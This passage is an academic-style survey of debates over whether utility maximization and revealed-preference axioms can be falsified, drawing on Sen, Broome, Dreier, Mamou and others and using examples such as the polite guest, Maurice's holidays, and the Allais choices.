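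Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, reject both Boland's treatment of the hypothesis as an all-and-some statement and Mongin's argument that such a statement is falsifiable. Rejecting both is consistent, because the words "there is something" do not put a claim beyond refutation, and a proof that assumes fixed bundles does not show that observation can refute a claim that does not fix them. Boylan and O'Gorman also find Boland's defence of a metaphysical core unconvincing.

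In 1983, Bruce Caldwell gave a different reason for thinking the hypothesis irrefutable, which is that it does not say what people maximize. Dasgupta and colleagues report that he compared it to saying that people maximize "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. They reply that we can test this claim without knowing. If glitch gives a single ranking of three specified options, then someone who chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first is not maximizing it.

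This reply is correct once somebody has specified the options, but specifying them may require knowing something about glitch. If glitch depends on the weather, stew on a cold day and stew on a hot day are different options. If glitch is money, they are different only if they cost different amounts. Hodgson, for example, defines payoff maximization for games in which the rewards have an explicit value that every player knows. If the reward is cash, a player who knowingly takes £5 when £10 is available is not maximizing payoffs. A defender who says that the player also cared about fairness is again saying only that the player maximized something. Caldwell was partly right, because saying what people maximize often settles which options count as the same.

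Games also show how a theorist can go wrong by describing the options in the most obvious way. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a two-player game in which the first player can choose strategy a, b or c. By the usual reasoning about what each player will rule out, the first player chooses a and gets a payoff of 2. If we remove b, the second player has reason to act differently, so a would now give the first player 0 and c would give 1, and the first player chooses c. The player took the better outcome each time, but a led to different outcomes in the two games. A theorist who treats the strategies as the options will instead see a reversal, because the player chose a over c in the first game and c over a in the second.

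Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can refute the maximization hypothesis by itself from choices made in surroundings the observer does not control. An apparent violation may mean that the observer has misidentified the options, and there are infinitely many other ways to describe them. The same problem prevents confirmation. Suppose a shopper takes coffee in a red tin over tea, and later takes tea over coffee in a blue tin. An observer who counts the tins as different options sees no inconsistency, but the choices are inconsistent if the shopper regards them as the same coffee.

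They add that every science has this problem of testing several claims at once, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis. A strange temperature reading may mean that a chemist's theory is wrong or that the thermometer is broken, but the chemist can check the thermometer against another one. To do something similar, an economist would need evidence, other than the choices in dispute, of whether the shopper regards the two tins as the same coffee.

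## Sen's view that choice alone cannot show inconsistency

A shopper may choose coffee over tea one day and tea over coffee the next. An observer cannot tell whether the shopper's preference has reversed without knowing which differences between the two days matter to the shopper. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen came to make a stronger claim, that it makes no clear sense to call a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as an aim or a norm. He reached this view over twenty years, starting from a narrower complaint about how economists use the word "preference".

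### Interests that every act serves

Suppose a man spends every Sunday with a tedious uncle when he could go fishing. Under revealed-preference theory, he prefers visiting his uncle. As Sen later summarized his 1973 article *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, this way of reading choices presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because there are other sources of information about preferences; the man could tell us that he finds the visits miserable. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one; the man may have promised his mother that he would go.

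*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports a related argument by Sen. If choices "reveal" a preference, the person must have some inner state for them to reveal, and whether they do reveal it is an empirical question. For example, a collector who badly wants a painting may walk past it so that the dealer does not raise the price.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen asks why economists kept assuming that people are selfish. The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth had written that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists. Part of Sen's explanation is that one can define a person's interests so that every act serves them. Suppose a woman gives £50 to famine relief instead of spending it on dinner. The economist says that she has revealed a preference for giving, assigns a higher utility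 to the option she preferred, and concludes that she has maximized her own utility. The same steps work for an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and notes that Joseph Butler argued against the idea in sermons published in 1726.

The argument uses "utility" in two senses. The woman's utility starts as a number that records her ranking and ends as her interest, yet the number would be the same if giving the money made her miserable. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains the distinction that Sen wanted to protect. If the woman gives because other people's hunger makes her unhappy, she acts from sympathy, and giving improves her own welfare. If she gives because she thinks she ought to, she acts from commitment, and she may end up worse off. A defender can reply that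 she was still serving her own welfare, because keeping a commitment brings satisfaction and breaking it brings guilt. This is Rothbard's "psychic profit" again. Sen answers that people value their commitments beyond any satisfaction they get from them. He could be wrong, but the defender rules out his claim by definition.

Sen directed the tautology charge at the claim that people are selfish, not at the claim that they are consistent. He agreed with Samuelson that revealed-preference theory is not meaningless, since choosing x over y and then promptly y over x would refute it. He doubted only that economists could easily test it outside the laboratory. Because people like variety, researchers should look at sequences of choices instead of single ones, but longer sequences give tastes more time to change. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable,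 some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it "patently false". These economists may not all have the same theory in mind, since definitional egoism is unfalsifiable for anyone whose choices are consistent, while the claim that people choose consistently from a fixed list of options can be falsified.

### Choices and statements

In 1977 Sen still used the word "inconsistent" much as other economists did. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". Part of his reasoning, as Gekker (2002) sets it out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, is that theorists have treated acts of choice as if they were statements. The statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other because they cannot both be true. Now take these two choices:

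C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

A person can make both choices. To get a contradiction, we have to turn each choice into a statement. If the person always picks the best option, according to a fixed ranking that concerns only x, y and z, then the first choice implies that x is better than y, and the second that y is at least as good as x. Those statements conflict, but they depend on an assumption about what the person is trying to do, which the choices alone do not establish.

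A revealed-preference theorist could answer that calling choices "inconsistent" only means that no single ranking of x, y and z produces them. Sen does not dispute the theorem that no such ranking exists. But in this sense, calling choices inconsistent is not a criticism of the person who makes them. To make it one, the theorist needs a further reason to think that a rational person would choose by such a ranking.

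Sen's examples all have the same form as the two choices above. The restaurant example comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Dean's diner, who switched from chicken to steak tartare, derives from theirs.

| Example | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit bowl | take nothing | take an apple | take another apple |
| Fasting | eat a little | eat nothing | eat well |
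| Invitation | have tea with an acquaintance | stay at home | have cocaine with the acquaintance |
| Restaurant | fish | steak | frogs' legs or fried snails |

Choices of this form are the simplest violation of WARP, so they violate SARP and the congruence axiom too. They also violate a weaker requirement, which economists call Chernoff's condition, condition α or contraction consistency:

if someone picks an option from a menu, they also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it.

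Here the person picks y from three options but not from two, which violates condition α. An economist who finds WARP too strict therefore cannot avoid Sen's examples by adopting condition α instead, even though it is weaker. For example, someone who would be equally content with a or b when choosing from that pair, but only with a when c is also available, violates WARP but satisfies condition α.

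### Menus that change what matters

A dinner guest would like an apple but takes nothing when only one is left in the bowl, because taking the last one would be rude. If there were two, the guest would take one, since that would no longer mean taking the last apple. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes Sen's comment that there is "nothing particularly 'inconsistent'" in this pair of choices.

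Sen's fasting example is similar. Refusing food when one could eat well is a fast, but refusing may no longer have that meaning when the only alternative is to go half-hungry. A person who would fast when there is plenty of food may therefore eat when there is only a little.

Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, develops Sen's case of a guest who, out of good manners, always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, the medium slice when a large one is added, the large slice when a huge one is added, and so on. Each addition produces a new violation of condition α, although the guest is following a very simple rule. The violations disappear if we describe the slices by rank, because the guest then always chooses the same option, the second largest.

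Describing slices by rank does not make every guest consistent. Suppose another guest has a modest appetite and takes the medium slice from both {small, medium} and {small, medium, large}. This guest is consistent if the options are sizes, but if they are ranks, the guest has taken the largest of two and the second largest of three, which violates condition α. Each guest is consistent under only one of the two descriptions, and we can't tell which one to use for each guest without knowing that the first cares about manners and the second about the amount of cake.

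Fairness can produce such cases as well as etiquette. Luce and Raiffa described an arbitrator who looks at how far each party falls short of the most they could have got. In a version with simple numbers, the arbitrator divides ten points between Ann and Bob and tries to make their shortfalls equal. If either of them could have had all ten, each gets five. Now suppose that a new rule limits Bob to five points. An equal split is still possible, but it would give Bob his maximum and leave Ann five points short of hers. The arbitrator instead gives Ann 7.5 and Bob 2.5, so that both are 2.5 points short. This violates condition α, because the arbitrator chose the equal split from the larger menu but rejected it when the menu shrank, even though it was still available. The arbitrator nevertheless applied the same idea of fairness both times, though one can dispute that idea.

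### Menus that carry information

The invitation and the restaurant show the same pattern of choice, but the extra option plays a different part in each. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a person they hardly know, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. They have learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, and Sen speaks here of the "epistemic value" of a menu. In the restaurant, a customer orders fish instead of steak, but switches to steak when the waiter mentions that the kitchen also has frogs' legs and fried snails. Like Dean's diner, the customer takes these dishes as a sign of a good kitchen.

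An ordinary ranking of outcomes can explain both cases once we allow for uncertainty. Suppose the customer gives a good steak 10 units of utility, fish 6 and a bad steak 0. Steak is then worth ordering only if the chance that it will be good is above 60%. If the customer puts that chance at 40% after reading the short menu and at 80% after seeing frogs' legs on offer, the customer should order fish the first time and steak the second. Bossert and Suzumura treat the invitation similarly. The person ranks tea in a house without cocaine above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house with it. When the acquaintance offers only tea, the house could be of either kind, and the person takes the chance. When the acquaintance also offers cocaine, the person knows which kind it is and stays at home.

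Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of case by asking whether we can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. We can do so for the customer, who cares about the quality of the steak and could have learned about it from a friend's report on the kitchen just as well as from the frogs' legs. The guest at dinner cares about not taking the last apple. Whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the bowl, and no further information about the apple would change the guest's mind.

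The information cases are the weaker support for Sen's view. Baccelli objects that the invitation example depends on the order of events. If the acquaintance offers tea and cocaine in March and only tea in April, the person will probably refuse both times, since they now know what the acquaintance is like, and two refusals satisfy condition α. A choice function assigns a choice to each menu regardless of order, and Baccelli thinks we should write it down only after the chooser has learned all they can from the menus. Gekker reports a related objection by the economist Kaushik Basu. Suppose the acquaintance invites the person to tea twice, and takes out a packet of cocaine while making the second invitation. The person may accept the first time and refuse the second, although the menu is tea or staying at home on both occasions. This person has no well-defined choice function on the domain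 of tea and staying at home, so an axiom can be neither satisfied nor violated.

These objections have force when someone deals repeatedly with the same host. They have less force when a customer eats in one unfamiliar restaurant on Monday and another on Tuesday, because he can't judge Monday's kitchen from Tuesday's menu. But the standard theory can easily account for that customer's choices, since a good steak and a bad steak are different outcomes that the theorist had recorded under one name. Beliefs can mislead an observer even when the menu stays the same. Schwarz cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman's point that someone who prefers apples to bananas may pass over an apple because he falsely believes it is made of wax.

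### Whether a better description answers Sen

The obvious response is to describe the options properly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, and once we list them separately, the guest no longer violates consistency. In *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, Dowding (2002) concedes to Sen that we have to look beyond the choice function to people's motives to tell whether they are behaving inconsistently. He says that explaining an act by its intention requires reference to the context in which the person chose. But he denies that this conflicts with revealed-preference theory or with standard accounts of utility, and argues that explanations by intention need those accounts. On this view, Sen's argument shows how to apply the theory without revealing a fault in it.

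Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose own framework for splitting options provides the better description, conclude that this response strengthens Sen's case. A theorist can separate the last apple from other apples only after learning that the guest cares about manners, and which ones. The guest's rule might concern any fruit that is the last of its kind, or only apples, or only mangoes when there are older people at the table. Each rule splits the options differently. A theorist who doesn't know the guest's rule will list the options simply as fruits and conclude that the guest is inconsistent.

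Anyone can see that an apple is the only one in the bowl without knowing the guest's motives, so a defender might say that the theorist needs no access to them. But the apple's position and the day of the week are just as visible, and if the theorist includes every visible difference in the description of an option, no option ever recurs and no choices can violate the axioms. The theorist therefore needs a reason for including only some differences, and the natural reason is that those are the ones the guest cares about.

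Bhattacharyya and colleagues also argue that economists cannot judge whether choices are coherent without a view about the person's goals, because choices that are coherent for one goal may be incoherent for another. This is their answer to economists who say they judge only coherence, whatever the person's goals. Economists normally leave it to others to say whether a goal such as torturing animals is irrational, but they take a view about the person's goals, usually without saying so, when they list the options. The same is true if they start from preferences instead of choices, because a theorist has to say what the preferences are about before checking whether they are transitive.

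Baccelli sharpens the argument by giving each of Sen's choosers a twin. The polite guest and the twin have the same beliefs and make the same choices from the same bowls, but the twin cares only about fruit, not manners. The guest is consistent but the twin is not, and this difference cannot come from their choices, which are identical.

A strict behaviourist would not accept that the twins are possible, because if the twin leaves the last apple every time, in every setting, it is unclear what it could mean to say that the twin does not care about manners. Presumably the twins would differ in some setting. Baccelli points out that once the host has had some fruit, the guest may be able to take the last apple without being rude. We would expect the polite guest to take it then, but would have no particular reason to expect this of the twin. A behaviourist can say that this wider pattern of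 choice is all we mean by a motive. This is a fair reply to the example, but it does not restore purely internal consistency. The polite guest faces the same choice between an apple and nothing before and after the host eats, and chooses differently each time. To read this as politeness, we already have to treat the apple before and the apple after as different options.

Baccelli agrees with Sen that conditions like α bind a rational person only given assumptions about what that person prefers, and that preferences help to decide what counts as one option. He is less persuaded that condition α has real exceptions, since in each of Sen's examples he finds a description of the options, sometimes an elaborate one, under which the condition holds. The person who fasts, for instance, cares about having a full table to refuse, so we should look at how that person would choose between tables. Baccelli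 suggests that a coherent choice always respects condition α in some way, even if we cannot say in advance how. Without some limit on the descriptions, this suggestion has little content, because indexing options by menu makes incoherent choices satisfy the condition too. It does have content in cases like the slices of cake, where describing the options by rank makes one guest's choices satisfy the condition and the other's violate it.

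### False rather than empty

Sen's examples contradict the tautology charge, which holds that no behaviour could violate utility theory. If the options are described only as an apple and nothing, the polite guest's choices violate condition α, so the condition is not empty. Sen's complaint is instead that economists wrongly treat such violations as failures of reason.

According to Gekker, Basu used this to defend the axioms. An axiom must be falsifiable to explain anything, so we should not be surprised that WARP and condition α are sometimes false, and how much this damages them depends on how often they fail. Basu guessed that such cases would not be marginal in political economy. This defense is sensible if the axioms are treated as predictions, but it gives them up as standards of rationality. If even one guest violates condition α without any mistake in reasoning, then violating it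 is not in itself a mistake.

Sen's positive account comes closer to a tautology. He thought the guest was still maximizing. As Osmani quotes him, the guest's ordering varies with the menu, but "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering". Taken alone, that is the irrefutable version of the maximization claim, which allows a separate ranking for every menu. Sen's account makes testable predictions only if it specifies the norm. If the guest's rule is never to take the last fruit of any kind, for example, we can predict that the guest will leave a single pear as well as a single apple, and we could be wrong.

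Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree with Dasgupta and colleagues that an economist can never be certain from choices alone that someone is choosing incoherently. But they also deny that there must be some concern that makes sense of every violation of an axiom, since people may sometimes just be incoherent. A defender who insists that there is always such a concern, and not just that there may be one we have not thought of, is making a claim that no behaviour could count against.

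Sen's 1995 essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, answers yes but grants that there are still practical reasons for using conditions of internal consistency. A researcher who has asked a household what it looks for in its weekly shopping, and learned that it cares about quantities and little else, can still apply GARP to its receipts. If the household fails the test, the researcher can say what it failed at, because the interview has already established that the household treats coffee in a red tin and coffee in a blue tin as the same good.

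## The view that rationality decides which options count as different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome argues that two outcomes are different options only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. An interview can show a researcher which differences a household cares about, but some of those may give nobody a good reason to choose one thing over another, and on his view they should not count. Sen had looked outside the choices to the chooser's aims and norms, and Broome also asks whether the chooser's reasons are good ones.

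### A traveller with circular preferences

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between home and Rome he prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. But between mountaineering and home he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. If H is home, R is Rome, M is mountaineering and ≻ means "is strictly preferred to", then

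H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

No ranking of the three holidays fits these preferences, yet Maurice has a reason for each. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because a trip to Rome is cultured. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to construct. They need only two considerations that conflict in some comparisons but not others.

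We can remove the circle by splitting "home" in two. Let Hᵣ be staying at home after turning down Rome, and Hₘ staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Maurice's preferences become

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ.

The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking. The split seems fair, because only Hₘ involves cowardice.

Filipović then introduces Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we count buying Fiat over Volkswagen and buying Fiat over Renault as different options, his preferences are no longer circular either. Herb's preferences have the same form as Maurice's, so a purely formal theory gives no grounds for approving of one man and criticizing the other.

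### Broome's dilemma

David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not go against reason. Broome calls people who think that no preference can be irrational "Humeans". Extreme Humeans stop there, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Economists who say that people may want whatever they like, as long as they are consistent, hold a moderate Humean view.

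Broome argues that this position is unstable. If moderate Humeans allow every split, then transitivity rules out no preferences, and they have become extreme Humeans. If they forbid some splits, they need a rule for deciding which. Broome's rule is to count two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them could rationally lead a person to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Being offered next to Volkswagen does not change what a Fiat share pays, so for someone who wants only high returns it is not a justifier. Fiat therefore counts as one option, and Herb's preferences are circular.

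Moderate Humeans could instead allow the split but require Herb to be indifferent between the two versions of Fiat. Herb ranks Fiat offered with Renault above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above Fiat offered with Volkswagen. By transitivity, he must strictly prefer the first version of Fiat to the second, which the indifference requirement forbids. Either rule gives transitivity content again, but only because reason rules out a particular preference of Herb's, whatever else he prefers, and a Humean cannot accept that.

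Broome accepts this consequence, and so is not a Humean. He thinks Maurice has a justifier if it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down mountaineering.

### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Moderate Humeans may answer that transitivity still constrains Maurice after the split. His four options form six pairs, but he can face only three of them: Hᵣ or R, R or M, and M or Hₘ. Transitivity requires him also to prefer Hᵣ to M, R to Hₘ, and Hᵣ to Hₘ. He would violate transitivity, for example, if he were indifferent between the two ways of staying at home.

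But Maurice can never choose between the options in each of these last three pairs. If someone offers him home or mountaineering, staying at home means turning down mountaineering, so Hᵣ is not available. Broome calls a preference "practical" if the person could have a choice between the two options, and "non-practical" otherwise. If we split all three holidays according to the alternative Maurice turns down, we get six options and 15 pairs, of which only three are practical. Since no option appears in more than one practical pair, Maurice can have any practical preferences without violating transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) quotes Broome's conclusion that even a moderate Humean must allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever".

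Non-practical preferences are also hard to define. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common in economics, on which someone prefers A to B if they would choose A when they had a choice between the two. He notes that it needs adjusting to allow for indifference. This definition does not clearly settle which of Hᵣ and Hₘ Maurice prefers, because he could never have a choice between them. He could decide which he prefers by asking which would be better. But then his preference would depend on a judgement about what is good, and Humeans do not think that preferences have to conform to such judgements.

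If any difference is enough to make two options count as distinct, Maurice's choices alone cannot show that his preferences are intransitive. An observer who wants to test transitivity therefore has to ask him about choices he could never face.

### The Allais choices and regret

The same problem arises for choices under risk. The French economist Allais published a famous pair of choices in 1953. Suppose a ticket drawn from a hundred determines the prize:

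| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, but D over C. Expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability and adds up the results, does not allow this combination. Tickets 12–100 give the same prize whether someone picks A or B, so they cancel out, and choosing A requires

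0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing).

The same tickets also cancel out between C and D, and choosing D requires the opposite inequality.

A defender can say that the two "nothings" are different. Someone who picks B and wins nothing has thrown away a certain million, and may regret it bitterly. Someone who picks D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 10 and $5 million is worth 12, and regret subtracts r from the value of winning nothing with B. The expected utilities are then

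A = 10, B = 10.1 − 0.01r, C = 1.1 and D = 1.2.

D is better than C, and A is better than B if r is greater than 10. The choices are consistent, although with these numbers the regret has to be worse than missing out on a million dollars.

The psychologist Amos Tversky discussed this defence in "A Critique of Expected Utility Theory" (1975). He pointed out that if theorists can describe the outcomes however they like, the theory is empty as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. If they describe outcomes only as sums of money, the theory has content, but many people's choices contradict it, and anyone who thinks regret matters has grounds for rejecting it as a standard. Tversky concluded that the real dispute was about how to interpret the outcomes, and that utility theory contains no rule for interpreting them.

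Broome's principle is such a rule. Regret is unpleasant, so it is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it, even for someone who thinks regret is pointless. The two outcomes are therefore different options for anyone who would feel the regret. If someone expects no regret, and the two outcomes don't differ in any other way that matters, then winning nothing is a single option and choosing A and D is irrational.

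On this view, no rational person violates the axiom, because any reason that justifies choosing A and D also justifies splitting the outcome. Some people still count as irrational under the axiom, so it is not empty. But nobody can challenge it with an example of a reasonable person who violates it, because Broome would redescribe that person's options.

The appeal to regret can be tested if the defender says when people feel it. With the tickets in the table, someone who picks D and draws ticket 1 has also missed a million dollars by not picking C. If they see the ticket and regret this as much as they would have with B, the value of D falls to 1.2 − 0.01r, which is less than the value of C when r is greater than 10. People who choose A to avoid regret should then choose C as well. A defender could reply that losing a certain million hurts more than losing an uncertain one, but would need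 evidence for this besides the choices of A and D.

### Which reasons are good enough

Broome's principle requires a way to tell justifiers from other differences. He holds that a fact about an outcome can be a justifier only if it changes how good the outcome is. Filipović tests this with another version of Maurice, who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. This Maurice prefers mountaineering to home because he would feel silly watching the documentary after refusing to go and see some mountains. If feeling silly justifies splitting "home", it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen does not justify splitting "Fiat".

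Broome partly answers this elsewhere in *Weighing Goods*, where he refuses to split an outcome merely because comparing it with different alternatives brings different considerations to mind. If Herb's hatred passes as soon as he has bought the shares, owning Fiat shares is just as good for him whatever he turned down. If the hatred would bother him for years, owning Fiat shares after refusing Volkswagen is worse for him, and the split seems justified.

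Filipović objects that this is circular, because we cannot tell whether the value of an outcome has changed without first deciding whether it is rational to distinguish the two versions. The objection is weaker for feelings, since we can find out whether Herb would be miserable before deciding whether his misery is reasonable. It is stronger for cowardice, because we cannot work out from the axioms whether staying at home is cowardly or how much that matters. Both depend partly on what people in Maurice's society expect of him.

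A further objection is that the principle brings value judgements into an empirical science. To predict Maurice's holidays, an economist needs to know whether he will think it cowardly to stay at home, not whether it is cowardly. The shopper who took coffee in a red tin over tea, but tea over coffee in a blue tin, is inconsistent under Broome's principle if the colour of a tin is no reason to prefer one coffee to another. But an economist who counts the tins as two options can rank the red tin first, tea second and the blue tin third, and predict that the shopper will choose the red tin over the blue one. Two economists could also agree about everything the shopper did but disagree about whether the shopper was consistent, because only one of them thought a tin's colour could be a good reason.

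This is a good reason for economists not to use the principle for forecasting, but Broome is mainly interested in ethics. In *Ethics out of Economics*, he points out that the formal theory applies to any relation that satisfies its axioms, including "is better than", and he thinks betterness probably satisfies them more closely than people's preferences do. What someone prefers can differ from what is better. Broome, for example, preferred to brush his teeth thoroughly although his dentist had hinted that this was wearing them out. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), Bermúdez objects that a theory of betterness cannot guide action, because people cannot use betterness in practical reasoning.

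### Letting the chooser decide

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) tries to save moderate Humeanism without letting anyone else judge Maurice's reasons. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how the two are related. If so, we may split the options to reflect that relation. If Maurice never noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or noticed but did not care, his preferences are irrational.

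Dreier also accepts non-practical preferences. Maurice can imagine staying at home without any cowardice and ask whether he would like that better than mountaineering. If he would not, his preferences violate transitivity even after the split. So transitivity constrains Maurice without requiring him to be indifferent between any two outcomes. But the evidence comes from what he says about imagined choices, so we still cannot test transitivity by looking only at what he does.

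Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may not prefer Hᵣ to M, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable.

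This shows that we cannot ask everyone the same question. For Mauricette we should split Rome, not home, and ask whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou considers a revised test that checks all such preferences, but thinks it would demand too much of people. If we split each of ten options according to which of the other nine it was offered with, we get 90 options and 4,005 pairs, of which only 45 are practical. In most cases, though, we could ask people what they care about and check only the comparisons where that matters.

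Filipović objects that Herb passes Dreier's test too. Herb could say that he cares about what Fiat is offered with, and that he would prefer Fiat offered with Renault to Volkswagen. His preferences would then be transitive, which is a problem for anyone who thinks them obviously irrational. But Filipović also says that Herb wants only a high return. If so, he fails the test, because Fiat pays the same whatever it is offered with. Herb passes only if he has some other aim, and Humeans do not criticize people's aims.

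Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory takes the description of the options as given and assumes that it includes everything the chooser cares about. Maurice can say that the description with three holidays is complete, or that the one with four options is, but not both. Under the theory, his preferences are irrational on the first description and acceptable on the second. A separate theory would be needed to determine which description is right. Mamou is correct that this keeps a moderate Humean's claims about consistency from being contradictory, but whether those claims forbid anything depends on which description is right, and Mamou's answer leaves that open.

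Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory gives the same answer however finely we divide the options, but Mamou concludes that it does not settle whether Maurice is entitled to distinguish home with cowardice from home without it. The theory treats the value of "home" as the average of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose home without cowardice is worth 10, Rome 7, mountaineering 4 and home with cowardice 1. If Maurice thinks the two kinds of home equally likely, plain "home" is worth 5.5, so he ranks Rome first, home second and mountaineering third, and his preferences don't form a circle. But when someone offers him home or mountaineering, he knows that staying home would be cowardly, so he values it at 1, below mountaineering.

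An experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows the appeal of Broome's stricter rule. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people choose a programme that will save 200 of them over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But most choose the second programme when the first is described as one in which 400 people will die, and the second as one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Mamou points out that we can call these choices inconsistent only if we assume that "200 saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome to the people choosing. Under Broome's principle we don't need to know how they see it, because the same people live and die either way, and the wording is no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who insisted that the wording mattered to them for its own sake would be consistent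 under Dreier's principle.

### Money pumps after redescription

As with the stamp collector, the money-pump argument depends on the person ending up with the same option they started with. This is a problem for moderate Humeans, who might hope to use money pumps to decide which splits to allow without judging whether the chooser's reasons are good.

Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip and will pay £5 for any swap he prefers. He pays to swap it for a trip to Rome, then pays again to stay at home instead. A dealer now offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would mean refusing the offer, which he considers cowardly, so he pays another £5 to go. He has his original trip back and is £15 poorer, even though his preferences over the four split options are transitive. Satisfying transitivity therefore did not prevent the loss.

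Broome replies that the dealer cheated. Before the last offer, Maurice had a holiday at home with no cowardice involved, and the offer turned it into something worse. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and says that being vulnerable to such practices is not evidence of irrationality. Filipović answers that the dealer knew nothing that Maurice did not, and that a money-pump argument for transitivity should show that transitivity protects people from exactly this kind of trade.

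Broome seems right that Maurice has lost something, but Herb can make the same complaint. He can say that when a dealer offers him Volkswagen shares, the offer spoils the Fiat shares he already owns. We can accept Maurice's complaint and reject Herb's only if we have already decided which differences are justifiers, so we cannot use money pumps to decide that.

They also assume that people always trade for whatever they prefer. If Herb found all three shares acceptable and kept the first one he was offered, nobody could pump him for money, although his preferences would still be circular. Filipović cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, who looked at more than 100 studies of people violating axioms of rationality and found no evidence that anyone had exploited those people in this way.

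Filipović proposes that we stop distinguishing options by what the chooser turned down. An option's history could still count, so $100 received as a gift and $100 stolen would be different options, because a person could end up with either one whatever the alternatives were. Staying at home would be the same option whether Maurice had refused Rome or mountaineering. This rule is easy to apply and gives transitivity plenty of content, but it leaves out things that people care about. Schwarz similarly complains that economists who define preferences only over bundles of goods do not allow for someone who cares about what is left for others, and he knows of no good solution. Filipović accepts that rationality does not require transitivity in every setting. Maurice's choices would then show that he has no single ranking of the three holidays, but not that he chose badly.

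## Models in which the menu or the chooser's reasons matter

Maurice has no single ranking of home, Rome and mountaineering, and Sen's polite guest has no single ranking of taking an apple and taking nothing. Several models describe such people by letting the menu, the setting or the chooser's reasons affect the choice. Each adds something to the list of options, such as a norm or a second ranking, and this addition may allow the model to fit any choices.

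The three-option case gives a rough way to compare them, since the standard theory allows six of its 24 possible patterns of choice.

### Norms that forbid some options

Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner published an early model of this kind in 1996. Their chooser ranks the options in the ordinary way but takes the next best when a single option ranks highest. If several options tie for best, the chooser takes any one of them. Suppose a guest likes all apples equally and prefers an apple to nothing. If the bowl holds one apple, that apple is the single best option, so the guest takes nothing. If it holds two, the apples tie for best and the guest takes one.

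This rule is as strict as the standard theory. With three options and no ties, the chooser takes the worse option from every pair and the middle one from the triple, so each of the six possible rankings produces one pattern of choices. The standard theory also allows six patterns, but none of these. A researcher can test the rule without knowing the chooser's ranking beforehand.

Bossert and Suzumura object that the rule covers too few cases. If the bowl holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples has to take the orange. But taking the orange is not necessarily more polite, because the other people at the table may prefer oranges.

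Their own model separates the norm from the ranking. The norm is a list of pairs (S, x), each of which forbids taking option x from menu S, and it must leave at least one permitted option on every menu. The chooser discards the forbidden options and takes the best of the rest. If A(S) is the set of permitted options on S, then

C(S) = {x in A(S) : x ≽ y for every y in A(S)},

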